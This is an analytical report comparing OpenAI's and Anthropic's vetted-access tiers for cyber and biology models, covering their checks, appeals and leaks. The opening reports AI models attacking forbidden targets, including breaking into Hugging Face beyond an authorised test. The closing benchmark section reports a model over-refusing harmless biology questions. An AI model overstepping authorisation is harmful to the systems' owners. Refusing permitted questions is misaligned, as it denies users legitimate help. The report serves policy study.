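The new model is also less likely to attack systems it has no permission to touch. Vetting users cannot remove this danger, because a model may go beyond a legitimate test that a trustworthy user requested, as OpenAI's own models did when they broke into Hugging Face. To measure the danger, OpenAI gave models a difficult assignment with easy but forbidden targets nearby. Without special safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked one of those targets in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber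 attacked none.

The older figure is concerning because OpenAI gave approved customers access to GPT-5.6-Cyber from August. At that rate, the model would have strayed five or six times in a hundred difficult assignments of this type. Customers were presumably using it with safety instructions and in settings with fewer baits, so the rate in practice may have been much lower.

At first OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers, and it planned to extend the model to the whole tier within weeks. By the end of November, OpenAI still required separate approval. Its help page for Daybreak gave these terms:

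| Models | Public | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
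| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing users only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

OpenAI names two tiers, but customers can be in at least four positions above the public. A Blue user may work alone or in an organisation that also has Red, in which case they get more from Astra. A Red organisation may or may not have approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Approval has no effect until an administrator enables it and the user turns it on for a request, so a Red customer who forgets to turn it on gets the public safeguards.

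Blue covers less of OpenAI's range than it did at its launch. In August it relaxed the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI then described as a frontier model. By late November OpenAI had released several newer models whose safeguards Blue alone does not relax. The terms for Astra are unclear. Riley reported on 5 November that OpenAI was extending early Astra access through Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers. According to the later help page, however, Blue users get fewer refusals on Astra only if their organisation also has Red. Individuals with early access may be exceptions to this rule, or may be using Astra with its ordinary safeguards.

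Individuals' access to Red also narrowed. In August, OpenAI offered both tiers to approved individuals and organisations. Its November page limits Red to organisations, though a few individuals may have access as exceptions, through a route that is not open to others.

OpenAI has not explained these changes on its help page. They fit a principle from its cybersecurity action plan, which called for stricter vetting and monitoring as a capability becomes more powerful or permissive. Astra's "Critical" rating would be a plausible reason to require Red. An independent researcher who joined Blue in August must now choose between an older model that refuses less and a newer one that has the same restrictions for them as for any other user.

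### Anthropic's move from a list to three tiers

Anthropic ran two separate schemes for about six months. Project Glasswing members used Mythos. Other security professionals could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which covered only Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic's less capable model families. Anthropic had announced the program in a footnote to the Glasswing launch, to help people whose work its new Opus safeguards would interrupt. The program had a single level of access and was free to join, according to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*.

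A small security firm could get an Opus model that refused less, but it could not get Mythos, whatever evidence it provided, unless Anthropic invited it into Glasswing. In August Anthropic announced that it would close this gap in stages, first by relaxing more safeguards on Opus and Sonnet and then by adding Mythos.

The combined scheme opened on 6 October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on the company's public models block most cyber work. The public can still use those models to review code, fix known problems and sort security alerts. More sensitive work requires access through one of three tiers.

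Defense Access covers a security team's daily work: responding to break-ins, analysing malware, writing rules that detect intruders, and confirming that suspected flaws are real. It is open to organisations and to individuals such as independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards by reporting flaws. Anthropic sets no default limit on how many people in an organisation can use it.

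Red Team Access adds offensive work, including authorised penetration testing and writing exploits, which are programs or methods that take advantage of a flaw. It is for testing firms and companies' own attack teams. An organisation can give it to at most 75 people.

Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on systems whose failure could hurt large numbers of people, such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that banks use to pay each other. It also covers research into the most severe techniques. Access is limited to 25 people, and Anthropic reviews every new applicant together with the US government. Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation. Anthropic expects most operators to use Defense Access, since they need to protect their systems more often than attack them.

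These limits can be stricter than they appear, because every administrator of an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform counts towards the total. A company with ten administrators would have room for only 15 testers under Specialized Access. If it exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose their relaxed safeguards until the number comes down. However, the limits also leave fewer accounts for an attacker to steal.

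At every level of access, Anthropic bans the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The first few bans apply even when the user has permission, so a shop that wanted to test its own website with a flood of traffic would apparently need another tool. The last ban does not cover users who conceal a malicious purpose.

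Daybreak's rules depend more on whether the user has authorisation. OpenAI forbids approved users from compromising a system with malicious intent, without authorisation, or beyond the scope of their authorisation. This allows unusual but legitimate tests, but it is harder to enforce automatically.

Anthropic moves Glasswing organisations into Specialized Access, its top tier, without requiring new approval for current models, according to an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*. Many of these organisations make software and would not obviously fit a tier for people who test the security of power grids by attacking them. New applicants must show that they are authorised to test such systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic had good reason not to cut off organisations that were halfway through repairing their software, but two similar software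 companies may now be in different tiers because Anthropic invited only one of them to join Glasswing in the spring.

By early December, Anthropic had added Mythos 5.2 to all three tiers, although the notice at the top of its help page, dated 6 October, still named only Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had also started accepting applications from companies that want to build certain defensive products on the models.

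### The two schemes compared

The table sets out the published terms as they stood between 30 November and 2 December 2026.

| | OpenAI Daybreak | Anthropic Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers above the public level | Blue and Red, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Defense, Red Team and Specialized |
| What mainly separates the tiers | Which models have relaxed safeguards | Which tasks users may carry out |
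| Lowest tier that relaxes safeguards on the newest models | Red (GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol) | Defense (Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) |
| Models for approved users only | GPT-5.5-Cyber, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, all in Red | Mythos, in every tier |
| Malware analysis and incident response | Blue | Defense |
| Penetration testing and exploit development | Red | Red Team |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure, with permission | No separate tier | Specialized |
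| Individuals | Blue only | Defense only |
| Maximum users per organisation | None stated | No default limit; 75; 25 |
| How access is switched on | An administrator enables it, then the user selects it for each request | By role or workspace for larger customers; automatically on individual and Team plans |
| Work for customers | Separate partner programme | Separate approval for each service or product |

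The two companies' schemes differ most in the lowest tier, which covers defensive work on the newest models at Anthropic but not at OpenAI. For example, a bug bounty hunter who works alone and has passed both companies' checks can use Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 to analyse malware or confirm a flaw. At OpenAI, the same person gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra.

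Anthropic's approach relies heavily on safeguards that must let Mythos help with defence but stop it from writing an exploit for the same user, even when the two requests look alike. If those safeguards fail, someone with only the lightest approval can use one of the most capable models in the world to write exploits. OpenAI's approach depends less on such distinctions, because Blue users get the newest models only with the public safeguards. However, independent defenders fall behind each time OpenAI releases a model and leaves it out of Blue.

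Despite their similar names, OpenAI's Red and Anthropic's Red Team are roughly equivalent only for penetration testing. An organisation that wants relaxed safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra joins Red even if all its work is defensive, whereas Anthropic would place the same organisation in Defense. The numbers of organisations in the two tiers are therefore not comparable.

The two companies also classify the work of proving that a flaw is real differently. Anthropic includes vulnerability validation in Defense. OpenAI lists vulnerability triage and checking repairs under Blue, and in August it put exploit validation under Red. Confirming a flaw often involves exploiting it in a safe setting, so the two companies may be splitting a single job between categories. Measuring how far the limits differ in practice would require putting the same requests to both, and neither company has published that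 comparison.

At the highest level of access, OpenAI requires extra approval for a particular model, GPT-6 Cyber, while Anthropic requires it for testing a particular kind of target, such as power grids. A laboratory that studies browsers and wants the strongest available help with exploits could ask OpenAI for GPT-6 Cyber, but it would struggle to show Anthropic that it needs the highest tier. It would probably lose little without that tier, because Anthropic's Red Team tier already includes Mythos 5.2 and exploit development.

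OpenAI's extra approval may also matter less than it seems. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks, but according to Riley, the AI security laboratory Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. Any Red customer can already use Astra with fewer refusals, so a team waiting for GPT-6 Cyber is missing the most if its projects involve long tasks.

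### Using the capability through someone else

Most organisations have no penetration testers and would gain little from a model that writes exploits. OpenAI and Anthropic offer them a more limited form of access, which provides the model's results without unrestricted use of the model.

Since August, large customers have been able to scan their own code with Mythos through a product called Claude Security. The customer chooses which code to scan and gets a list of flaws with suggested repairs, which a person has to approve. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is most likely when someone can steer a model directly. A customer who receives only a repair or an alert has far less opportunity for misuse. Critics of vetting would prefer this narrower kind of product, and Anthropic offered it more widely than direct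 access to Mythos.

Anthropic restricts the scans to code that the customer owns, so its protection against people scanning stolen code depends partly on how well it can check ownership.

Security firms can also use the models for clients, under different conditions. Anthropic distinguishes three arrangements. In a managed service, the firm's own staff run the model and give the client finished work, such as a report. In a "constrained" product, clients can use a tool built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output. In an "unconstrained" product, clients could write their own prompts. By December Anthropic was accepting applications for managed services and, with Defense Access, for constrained products, but not yet for unconstrained ones.

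In June, OpenAI opened a partner programme that lets security vendors build its cyber models into what they sell. Ordinary Daybreak approval does not cover this. It allows users to test systems they do not own, with explicit permission, but forbids them to extend Daybreak to customers. This probably means that a testing firm's staff may use the model to examine a client's network, but the client may not use it. Anthropic's rules for managed services make that distinction explicit and require approval for such work. A firm doing the same work with both companies' models may need one approval from OpenAI and two from Anthropic.

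The companies have also subsidised some of the defenders who can least afford the models. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing and later $35 million to open-source security. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched free scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to the people who protect power, water and transport systems. OpenAI has pledged $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups including local governments, community banks and operators of critical infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*.

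Better access does not directly make software safer, because much work remains after flaws are found. Under Patch the Planet, OpenAI's project with the security firm Trail of Bits, AI-assisted reviews of 65 open-source projects had produced 1,885 findings and 661 repairs, of which maintainers had accepted 458. The share of flaws still unfixed cannot be calculated from these figures, because some findings may be duplicates or mistakes and one repair can settle several findings. After six months of Glasswing, Anthropic's partners had found many flaws, but the company did not think the partners had reduced the risk enough.

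### What other developers offer

According to Riley, Google gave vetted defenders first access to its Gemini 4 Argon model when the model launched in September 2026. This is an example of both staged release and differential access. It is less clear whether Google also has lasting tiers, with different safeguards for different users.

Google and Microsoft were among the first Glasswing partners, and both sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, where approved customers can use all three tiers. Anthropic still decides who qualifies and for what level of access, even when a company buys Mythos through Microsoft. These sales therefore don't show what Microsoft would require for a model of its own.

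Riley's account of the market mentions no comparable scheme at Microsoft, xAI, Meta, Mistral or the main Chinese developers. Because the account is a short news story about an OpenAI release, the omission is only weak evidence that these companies offer vetted defenders nothing beyond their public models.

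## How applicants prove that they can be trusted

To approve someone for one of these tiers, a developer has to believe that they are who they say they are, do the work they describe, have permission to test the systems in question, and can keep other people out of their account. All four conditions are necessary, because a genuine, skilled tester with a well-protected account can still attack a system whose owner never agreed to a test. OpenAI and Anthropic ask for a good deal of evidence about identity and account security, a varying amount about the work, and very little about permission.

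### Identity

Anthropic asks individuals for their original passport or other government photo ID, and sometimes for a live selfie. Someone applying on behalf of an organisation also gives its legal name, address and business registration number. OpenAI uses the company Persona to verify individuals' documents. For organisations, Persona runs a "Know Your Business" check, and OpenAI then reviews eligibility and suitability itself, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. OpenAI accepts only adults as individual applicants and does not offer Daybreak in every region.

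A passport check is good evidence that a real person is behind the account, but not of what that person plans to do. A company registration number is weaker evidence, because it shows that the company exists but not who controls it or who will write the prompts. Anthropic requires some small testing firms to have been registered for at least a year, which prevents anyone from qualifying by that route with a brand-new company, though an attacker could wait a year or buy an older one.

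### The work

For Defense Access, Anthropic's lowest tier, applicants describe their security work in their own words. Red Team Access requires evidence that Anthropic can check, and the company prefers links to public registries or certificate issuers' own pages. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

A testing firm needs one proof in its own name, such as an accreditation from a body like CREST or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm with no such proof must instead supply the year-old registration, public information about its services, at least two testers with certifications in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. A company's own attack team gives its leader's name and its rough headcount, shows that the company has a security programme, and proves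 its skill with certifications, public research or a redacted report.

A firm with one recent CVE credit can therefore submit it in place of all four items on the smaller firms' list. It may find applying easier than a firm with five years of satisfied clients but no public discoveries.

OpenAI publishes no comparable list. It may ask about an organisation's cybersecurity capabilities and what the organisation wants to use the models for. It then weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. This means OpenAI can accept unusual applicants who would fail a checklist, but applicants can't tell in advance whether they qualify.

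Certifications and published vulnerabilities mainly show skill, which criminals also need, though a public record also gives the applicant a reputation to protect. Redacted reports are harder to judge because the redactions may remove the details Anthropic would need to confirm the work with the client.

### Permission to test

Anthropic requires proof of authority for Specialized Access. It also requires in-house and government attack teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A small testing firm may submit a redacted contract, but that proves only that one client agreed to one piece of work.

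OpenAI relies on its contract with organisations, in which customers warrant that their application is accurate and promise to use the models only for legitimate, authorised work. If they break the terms and a third party makes a claim, they have to cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual limits on their liability. This gives an established security firm with assets to protect a strong reason to be accurate and follow the terms, but it probably won't deter someone who applied in order to commit a crime.

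Neither company's published requirements oblige users to submit written permission from each system's owner before testing it. Such a rule would be slow and expensive for firms that test many networks. Without it, the developer may learn only from its monitoring or from the victim that a user lacked permission.

### Account security

Anthropic's requirements are stricter at higher tiers. For Defense Access, an organisation attests that it uses multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity to the password. It must also replace its API keys, the codes that let software log in, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it must use a form of authentication that resists fake login pages, and Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys. Red Team Access also requires background checks, company accounts, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing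 network traffic. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices.

OpenAI is strictest with individuals. Before they can start the identity check, they need a paid plan, a setting called Advanced Account Security and at least one physical security key. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not count. OpenAI disables password login and ordinary email recovery for these accounts, so a user who loses every key and recovery code may never get back in. Organisations must instead enforce single sign-on wherever they use Daybreak Red, and by default they can reach GPT-6 Cyber through the API only from approved network addresses.

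Anthropic relies on applicant organisations' own statements for much of its evidence about their security. Its software can enforce the rules on API keys, but it can't assess the quality of a background check.

*Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a booming illicit trade in hijacked AI accounts. Strong login methods don't fully prevent hijacking because, as Gizmodo explains, someone who steals an active session can use it without logging in. Controlled devices and network limits reduce that risk, but they do little to stop an approved employee from misusing their own account.

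### Data retention

A developer that keeps prompts and outputs can catch some of the misuse that an application would not reveal. Anthropic requires retention by default, along with human review of automated warnings. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, the programme's original form, shows that the company at first turned away organisations with zero data retention. An organisation that already has an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can now use the programme for internal work without retention. Anthropic is also preparing a system that will let eligible customers store the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

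OpenAI's approval for Daybreak does not include zero data retention. An organisation that wants it must request it separately for the specific service it will use. Projects that combine zero data retention with GPT-6 Cyber generally also need an arrangement that OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing.

Storing prompts is risky for defenders, because a thief who stole months of them could get a list of an organisation's weaknesses, including some it has not yet fixed.

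### From application to decision

Each organisation submits one application to Anthropic through an administrator, who cannot edit or cancel it afterwards. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though in early December high demand was slowing Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access. An applicant who asks for a higher tier and qualifies for a lower tier gets the lower tier while the review continues.

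To apply to OpenAI, an administrator submits the form and a contact person completes Persona's check. OpenAI then decides separately on Blue and Red. It publishes no target time for this.

Applicants must keep meeting conditions after they are approved. OpenAI's customers must report material changes to their answers and any suspected misuse of their logins. At Anthropic's two higher tiers, administrators can add only people from the team named in the application. Individuals approved by OpenAI can lose access if they drop their paid plan or security key, and those who lose it for account security reasons must repeat the identity check.

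Both companies can also withdraw access at their own discretion. Anthropic can do this in response to activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's terms are broader and let it take any action it considers necessary to protect its services or business, including suspension without a refund.

### Work for clients and products for customers

Anthropic's ordinary approval covers work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, as well as independent bug bounty research on somebody else's software. Work for clients needs separate approval. To get it, a firm explains who operates the model and what customers receive, and names a company officer who signs off on the arrangement. Anthropic aims to answer in about a week. A firm that serves customers without this approval can lose its place in the programme.

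OpenAI's rules are less clear. Ordinary Daybreak approval seems to let a testing firm's staff examine a client's network with permission, but OpenAI's onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services" from the internal work that Daybreak covers. A firm that sells tests therefore probably needs two approvals from each company, one for its own access and one for its client work.

A firm that wants to use OpenAI's models in client work registers its interest in the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, and OpenAI gets in touch if it considers the firm's plans a good fit. The two build and check the service together before launch. Partners can put the models into products with limited functions, or have their own trained staff use the models and give customers the results. This can include penetration testing with Daybreak Blue or Red, according to an OpenAI announcement carried by Pipeline,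 a trade publication. OpenAI does not publish its criteria for a good fit. Anthropic's forms are at least clearer about what a firm has to submit.

### Four applicants

Suppose that four honest applicants approach both companies. The table shows where the published rules would probably take them.

| Applicant | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bug hunter | Defense at most | Blue at most |
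| Two-year-old penetration-testing firm | Can apply for Red Team with a set list of evidence; separate approval for client work | Blue, or Red after a separate decision; partner programme for client work |
| Hospital's security team | Defense | Blue, or Red for fewer refusals on the newest models |
| Firm serving mainly military customers | Case by case | Government route for approved defensive work; otherwise case by case |

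The bug hunter faces the clearest limits, since even an outstanding record won't get an individual into Anthropic's or OpenAI's more permissive tiers through the normal process. The hunter can expect an answer from Anthropic within about two days. OpenAI requires a hardware key and may reject the application without explanation.

The testing firm is old enough for Anthropic's small-firm route. If it has two certified testers, a public description of its services and a recent redacted report, it has the required evidence for Red Team Access, though Anthropic warns that having this evidence doesn't guarantee approval. The security controls may be harder for a firm of three people, who would need background checks and organisation-controlled devices. Even then, Red Team approval alone would let the firm attack only its own systems, and its business is testing other organisations' systems. At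 OpenAI, almost everything after the business check depends on judgment.

Anthropic's rules suggest that the hospital should apply for Defense Access. If it hires an outside firm to test its network, that firm has to apply instead. If the hospital won't let anyone keep its prompts, perhaps because they could contain patient details, it would need an exemption, and Anthropic does not explain on its programme page how it grants these. At OpenAI, the hospital could also ask for a subsidy through *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, where critical infrastructure organisations and nonprofits can register their interest, with no promise of money or access.

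The military supplier faces the most uncertainty. In October, Anthropic listed factors that might make an organisation ineligible. One was mainly serving military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because of the greater risk that the capabilities would be passed on or repurposed. Anthropic promised a "more cautious approach" rather than a ban. By early December the list was no longer on the page. Applicants can't tell whether Anthropic changed the policy or only shortened the page. Government attack teams can apply for Red Team Access, so state work does not in itself disqualify an applicant.

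OpenAI's rules are more definite about some of this firm's work. Contractors and defence companies can use its government programme to support an approved government mission, a government environment or infrastructure that a government has recognised as protected. They may not use it for offensive operations or their own general corporate security. A firm could therefore apply for access to defend an army's payroll system, but not to build tools for breaking into foreign networks. The published terms don't specify how OpenAI treats such a firm when it applies to ordinary Daybreak to protect its own offices.

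### Refusals, errors and appeals

Applicants have had very different experiences with the two companies. AppSec Santa (2026), a one-person research practice, applied to Anthropic in May after Claude refused to help analyse a malicious program that targeted AI coding tools. The application cited published work on the program. Anthropic approved it after three hours and 27 minutes, and Claude then answered the same question. This was under the old scheme, which had a single level of access. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, also reports approval within days but doubts that the remaining limits are a hard security control.

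OpenAI's community forum contains many complaints about verification. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes failing OpenAI's check several times after passing Persona's. Anthropic had approved the same person instantly. A teammate passed OpenAI's check after trying several devices. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi, a bug bounty hunter, reports a check that kept failing and restarting. Another user replied that the process had worked on an Apple device after trouble on Windows and Android. If the device affects the result, some refusals are technical faults unrelated to trust.

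The best-documented failure came in August 2026, when some approved users lost access to Daybreak Blue. OpenAI blamed a technical issue, apologised and told them to verify again. Several people posting in the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* verified again and learned that they were now ineligible. One of them had used the model for more than a month. Support staff had confirmed that an OpenAI error had removed this person's access, but could not restore the earlier approval.

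Forum posts can't show how common such problems are, since people whose applications go smoothly rarely write about it. But OpenAI confirmed the August error, and stated that month that verification did "not support retries or appeals". By late November, it allowed applicants to try again if the verification process offered another attempt. Support staff still cannot reverse a decision or give details of the checks behind it.

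Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, and recommends doing so if they have stronger evidence or their circumstances have changed. It does not promise to give reasons or have a different person review the case. Neither company's rules include an appeal to anyone outside the company, so a security firm that suspects it was rejected because it competes with the developer has no independent reviewer to turn to.

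Easy reapplication also helps malicious applicants. In the earlier example, one with a 10% chance of passing each time would probably get in within seven attempts, which would take a little over six weeks at Anthropic's minimum interval. The real odds should be worse for someone who keeps applying under the same name, because Anthropic can compare the applications.

Detailed reasons for a rejection could also help attackers, who would learn which forged document or invented employer to improve. That justifies keeping some details secret, but not refusing to give any reason. Without revealing how it detects fraud, a developer could tell applicants that a document was unreadable, that their region isn't served or that their employer couldn't be confirmed. Anthropic did part of this when it published general grounds for ineligibility in its October list, but it didn't tell individual applicants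 which ground applied to them.

### Restricted access in the wrong hands

People have also got access without approval. In April 2026, a handful of users of a private online forum reached Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). The group used the access of one member, who worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (2026). They reportedly kept using the model, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

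A stricter application form for partners would not have prevented this, because the weakness was on the developer's side. Contractors who help run a model also need checks and controls, but the published requirements for applicants don't cover them.

In June there was a more serious but unconfirmed report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) attributed the report to an anonymous source.

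David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the April leak "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. A simple calculation supports his point. If each person independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 95% with 3,000 people, about 7% with the 75 people that Anthropic allows an organisation at its Red Team tier, and about 2.5% with the 25 allowed under Specialized Access. These limits protect each organisation better than they protect the whole scheme, because 40 organisations with 75 users each also add up to 3,000 people.

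### Approval and readiness

An organisation can pass every check and still use the model badly. Kale (2026), in *The waitlist is not the control*, argues that getting access from a vendor does not make a business ready to use cyber AI, and that the business needs its own guardrails. A hospital might point an approved model at live systems and crash the one that tracks medication. Or its team might receive 400 reports of possible flaws in a week but have time to investigate only ten.

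The developers can reply that their conditions already cover some of this. Named users, controlled devices and single sign-on are useful preparation for any powerful tool. In its onboarding guide, OpenAI advises organisations to start with a small, clearly limited task, decide who will run it and who will review it, and keep people involved in high-impact findings and repairs. This answers only part of Kale's objection. OpenAI can't supply a reviewer who understands the hospital's network, and neither company lists a safe test environment or the capacity to make repairs among its entry requirements.

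Some security firms advertise their admission to developers' access schemes. In *Secure.com Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program*, the firm calls Anthropic's vetting "an independent read on how we operate, not a marketing badge". Anthropic may have looked closely at Secure.com, but its current published requirements for Defense Access are a business check, a description of the work and the firm's own statement about its security controls. A customer would be wrong to treat that as an audit. SecurityWeek also warns that some vendors who claim to work with AI developers may not. A hospital choosing a testing firm would learn more by asking which tier the firm has, whether the developer has approved the service being offered, and who checks the model's findings before they reach the client.

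## Access for biologists and other scientists

Developers put biologists through many of the same checks as security professionals, but a wrong decision in biology can do irreversible harm. A browser maker can fix a flaw and update every user within days, but a vaccine against a dangerous pathogen may take months or years, too late for anyone who has already died. Giving defenders early access to a model therefore achieves less in biology than in software. They can use the time to improve tests, surveillance and treatments, but they can't remove the human body's vulnerability to pathogens.

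A check also has to be better when a malicious user could do more harm. In the earlier worked example, admitting the applicants who passed stopped being worthwhile once one malicious user did about 1,830 times as much harm as one honest user did good. A malicious user who got help with a pathogen that could cause an epidemic might well do more harm than that.

Biologists also have different evidence to offer than security researchers do. A bug hunter can show a public record of discoveries, and a penetration tester can get permission from a system's owner. Nobody owns a virus or can consent for everyone who might catch it. The nearest substitute is an institution that employs the scientist, reviews the safety of experiments and controls the laboratory, so developers mostly check whether an applicant works for one.

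It is hard to tell from a request alone whether its purpose is legitimate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom.

The evidence on how much AI would help an attacker is mixed, and some of it is old. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without models from mid-2025. The models gave no statistically significant advantage overall, though they seemed to help with some steps. So many people in both groups failed to finish that the trial could easily have missed an effect. Models have improved since then. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports a clear rise in biological capability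 across model generations, even when refusals count against a model's score. Anthropic concluded from its own assessments that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere.

### Programmes for life scientists

Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so that people in other fields could start using it. In August 2026 the company retrained the filter, which cut diversions of biology requests to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. This mainly helped people with questions about health, education and clinical work. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use Fable 5 for their work.

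Biologists and other scientists can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the programme includes the company's most capable model for biology. Anthropic keeps Mythos prompts and outputs for 30 days by default, and its temporary exemption for customers with zero data retention mentions only the cybersecurity programme. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026), a study of academic access schemes, reports that standard approval lasts a year and high-risk approval about six months, and that the terms divide accountability between parties.

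OpenAI has several programmes for life scientists. Under one, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, organisations apply to use the company's mainline models for biology. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, public health work and supervised teaching.

The terms place most of the responsibility on the customer. The customer must have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees access. It must tell OpenAI about any suspected misuse within 24 hours. As with Daybreak, the customer covers third-party claims that arise from a breach, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to this.

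OpenAI's most capable biology models belong to a separate family, GPT-Rosalind. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the first of them in April for business customers in the United States, and an update in September opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide. Early users included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna. In its *Request access* form for the preview, OpenAI asked for research with a clear public benefit, strict control of accounts and a designated person accountable for safety.

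By November, GPT-Rosalind had two tiers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The Discovery tier is for everyday tasks such as analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. The Research tier is for frontier biology and requires further review. It includes a more permissive version of the 5.5 model and, for a limited set of organisations, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, perhaps because it has vetted them less thoroughly.

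OpenAI limits GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners with strong security and governance, according to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). It trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and calls trusted access the primary safeguard. A mistaken approval could therefore do more damage than it would with a model that refuses dangerous requests from everyone.

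OpenAI also offers GPT-Rosalind to government and allied partners with approved public health and biodefence missions. Selected institutions with existing service agreements can ask their account representative about another scheme, described in OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. The scheme permits more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocks help with weapons. OpenAI doesn't explain in its terms how this scheme differs from Trusted Access for Biology Research, so a laboratory may struggle to tell which one it needs.

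### BioTIER and the line between public and restricted biology

All these programmes need a line between the biology that anyone may ask about and the biology reserved for vetted scientists. Each developer draws its own. BioTIER, a set of 542 test questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, offers a line that they could share:

| Set | Content | Who should get an answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---:|
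| Catastrophe Avoidance | A narrow range of knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe | Nobody, except vetted people checking that developers have removed it | 249 |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | Detailed research methods with notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists with institutional oversight | 149 |
| Related Biology | Ordinary biology and harmless questions about risky subjects | Everyone | 144 |

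Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the questions by hand. Each question went through three rounds of review and stayed in only if the reviewers agreed. The specialists varied the tone, length and apparent expertise of the questions, because otherwise a model that only reacts to alarming words could score well. A separate label marks questions about pathogens and toxins that governments already regulate, so a developer could refuse to answer those even for verified scientists.

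Marshall and colleagues asked 52 models from ten developers each question ten times. They used three AI models to judge whether each response contained the requested information. A response with a warning attached still counted as an answer.

Scores on the first two sets, which a model should refuse to discuss with the general public, ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eight Claude models scored above 90%. OpenAI's full-size GPT-5 models mostly scored between about 65% and 75%. The best open-weight model, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, scored 47.1%.

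Most models answered more than 98% of the questions that they should answer for everyone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was the best at withholding dangerous material, answered only 76.3%, the lowest share of any model. Most of the questions it wrongly refused were on subjects close to dangerous ones, so a student who asks a basic question about biosafety is more likely to be refused than one who asks about photosynthesis.

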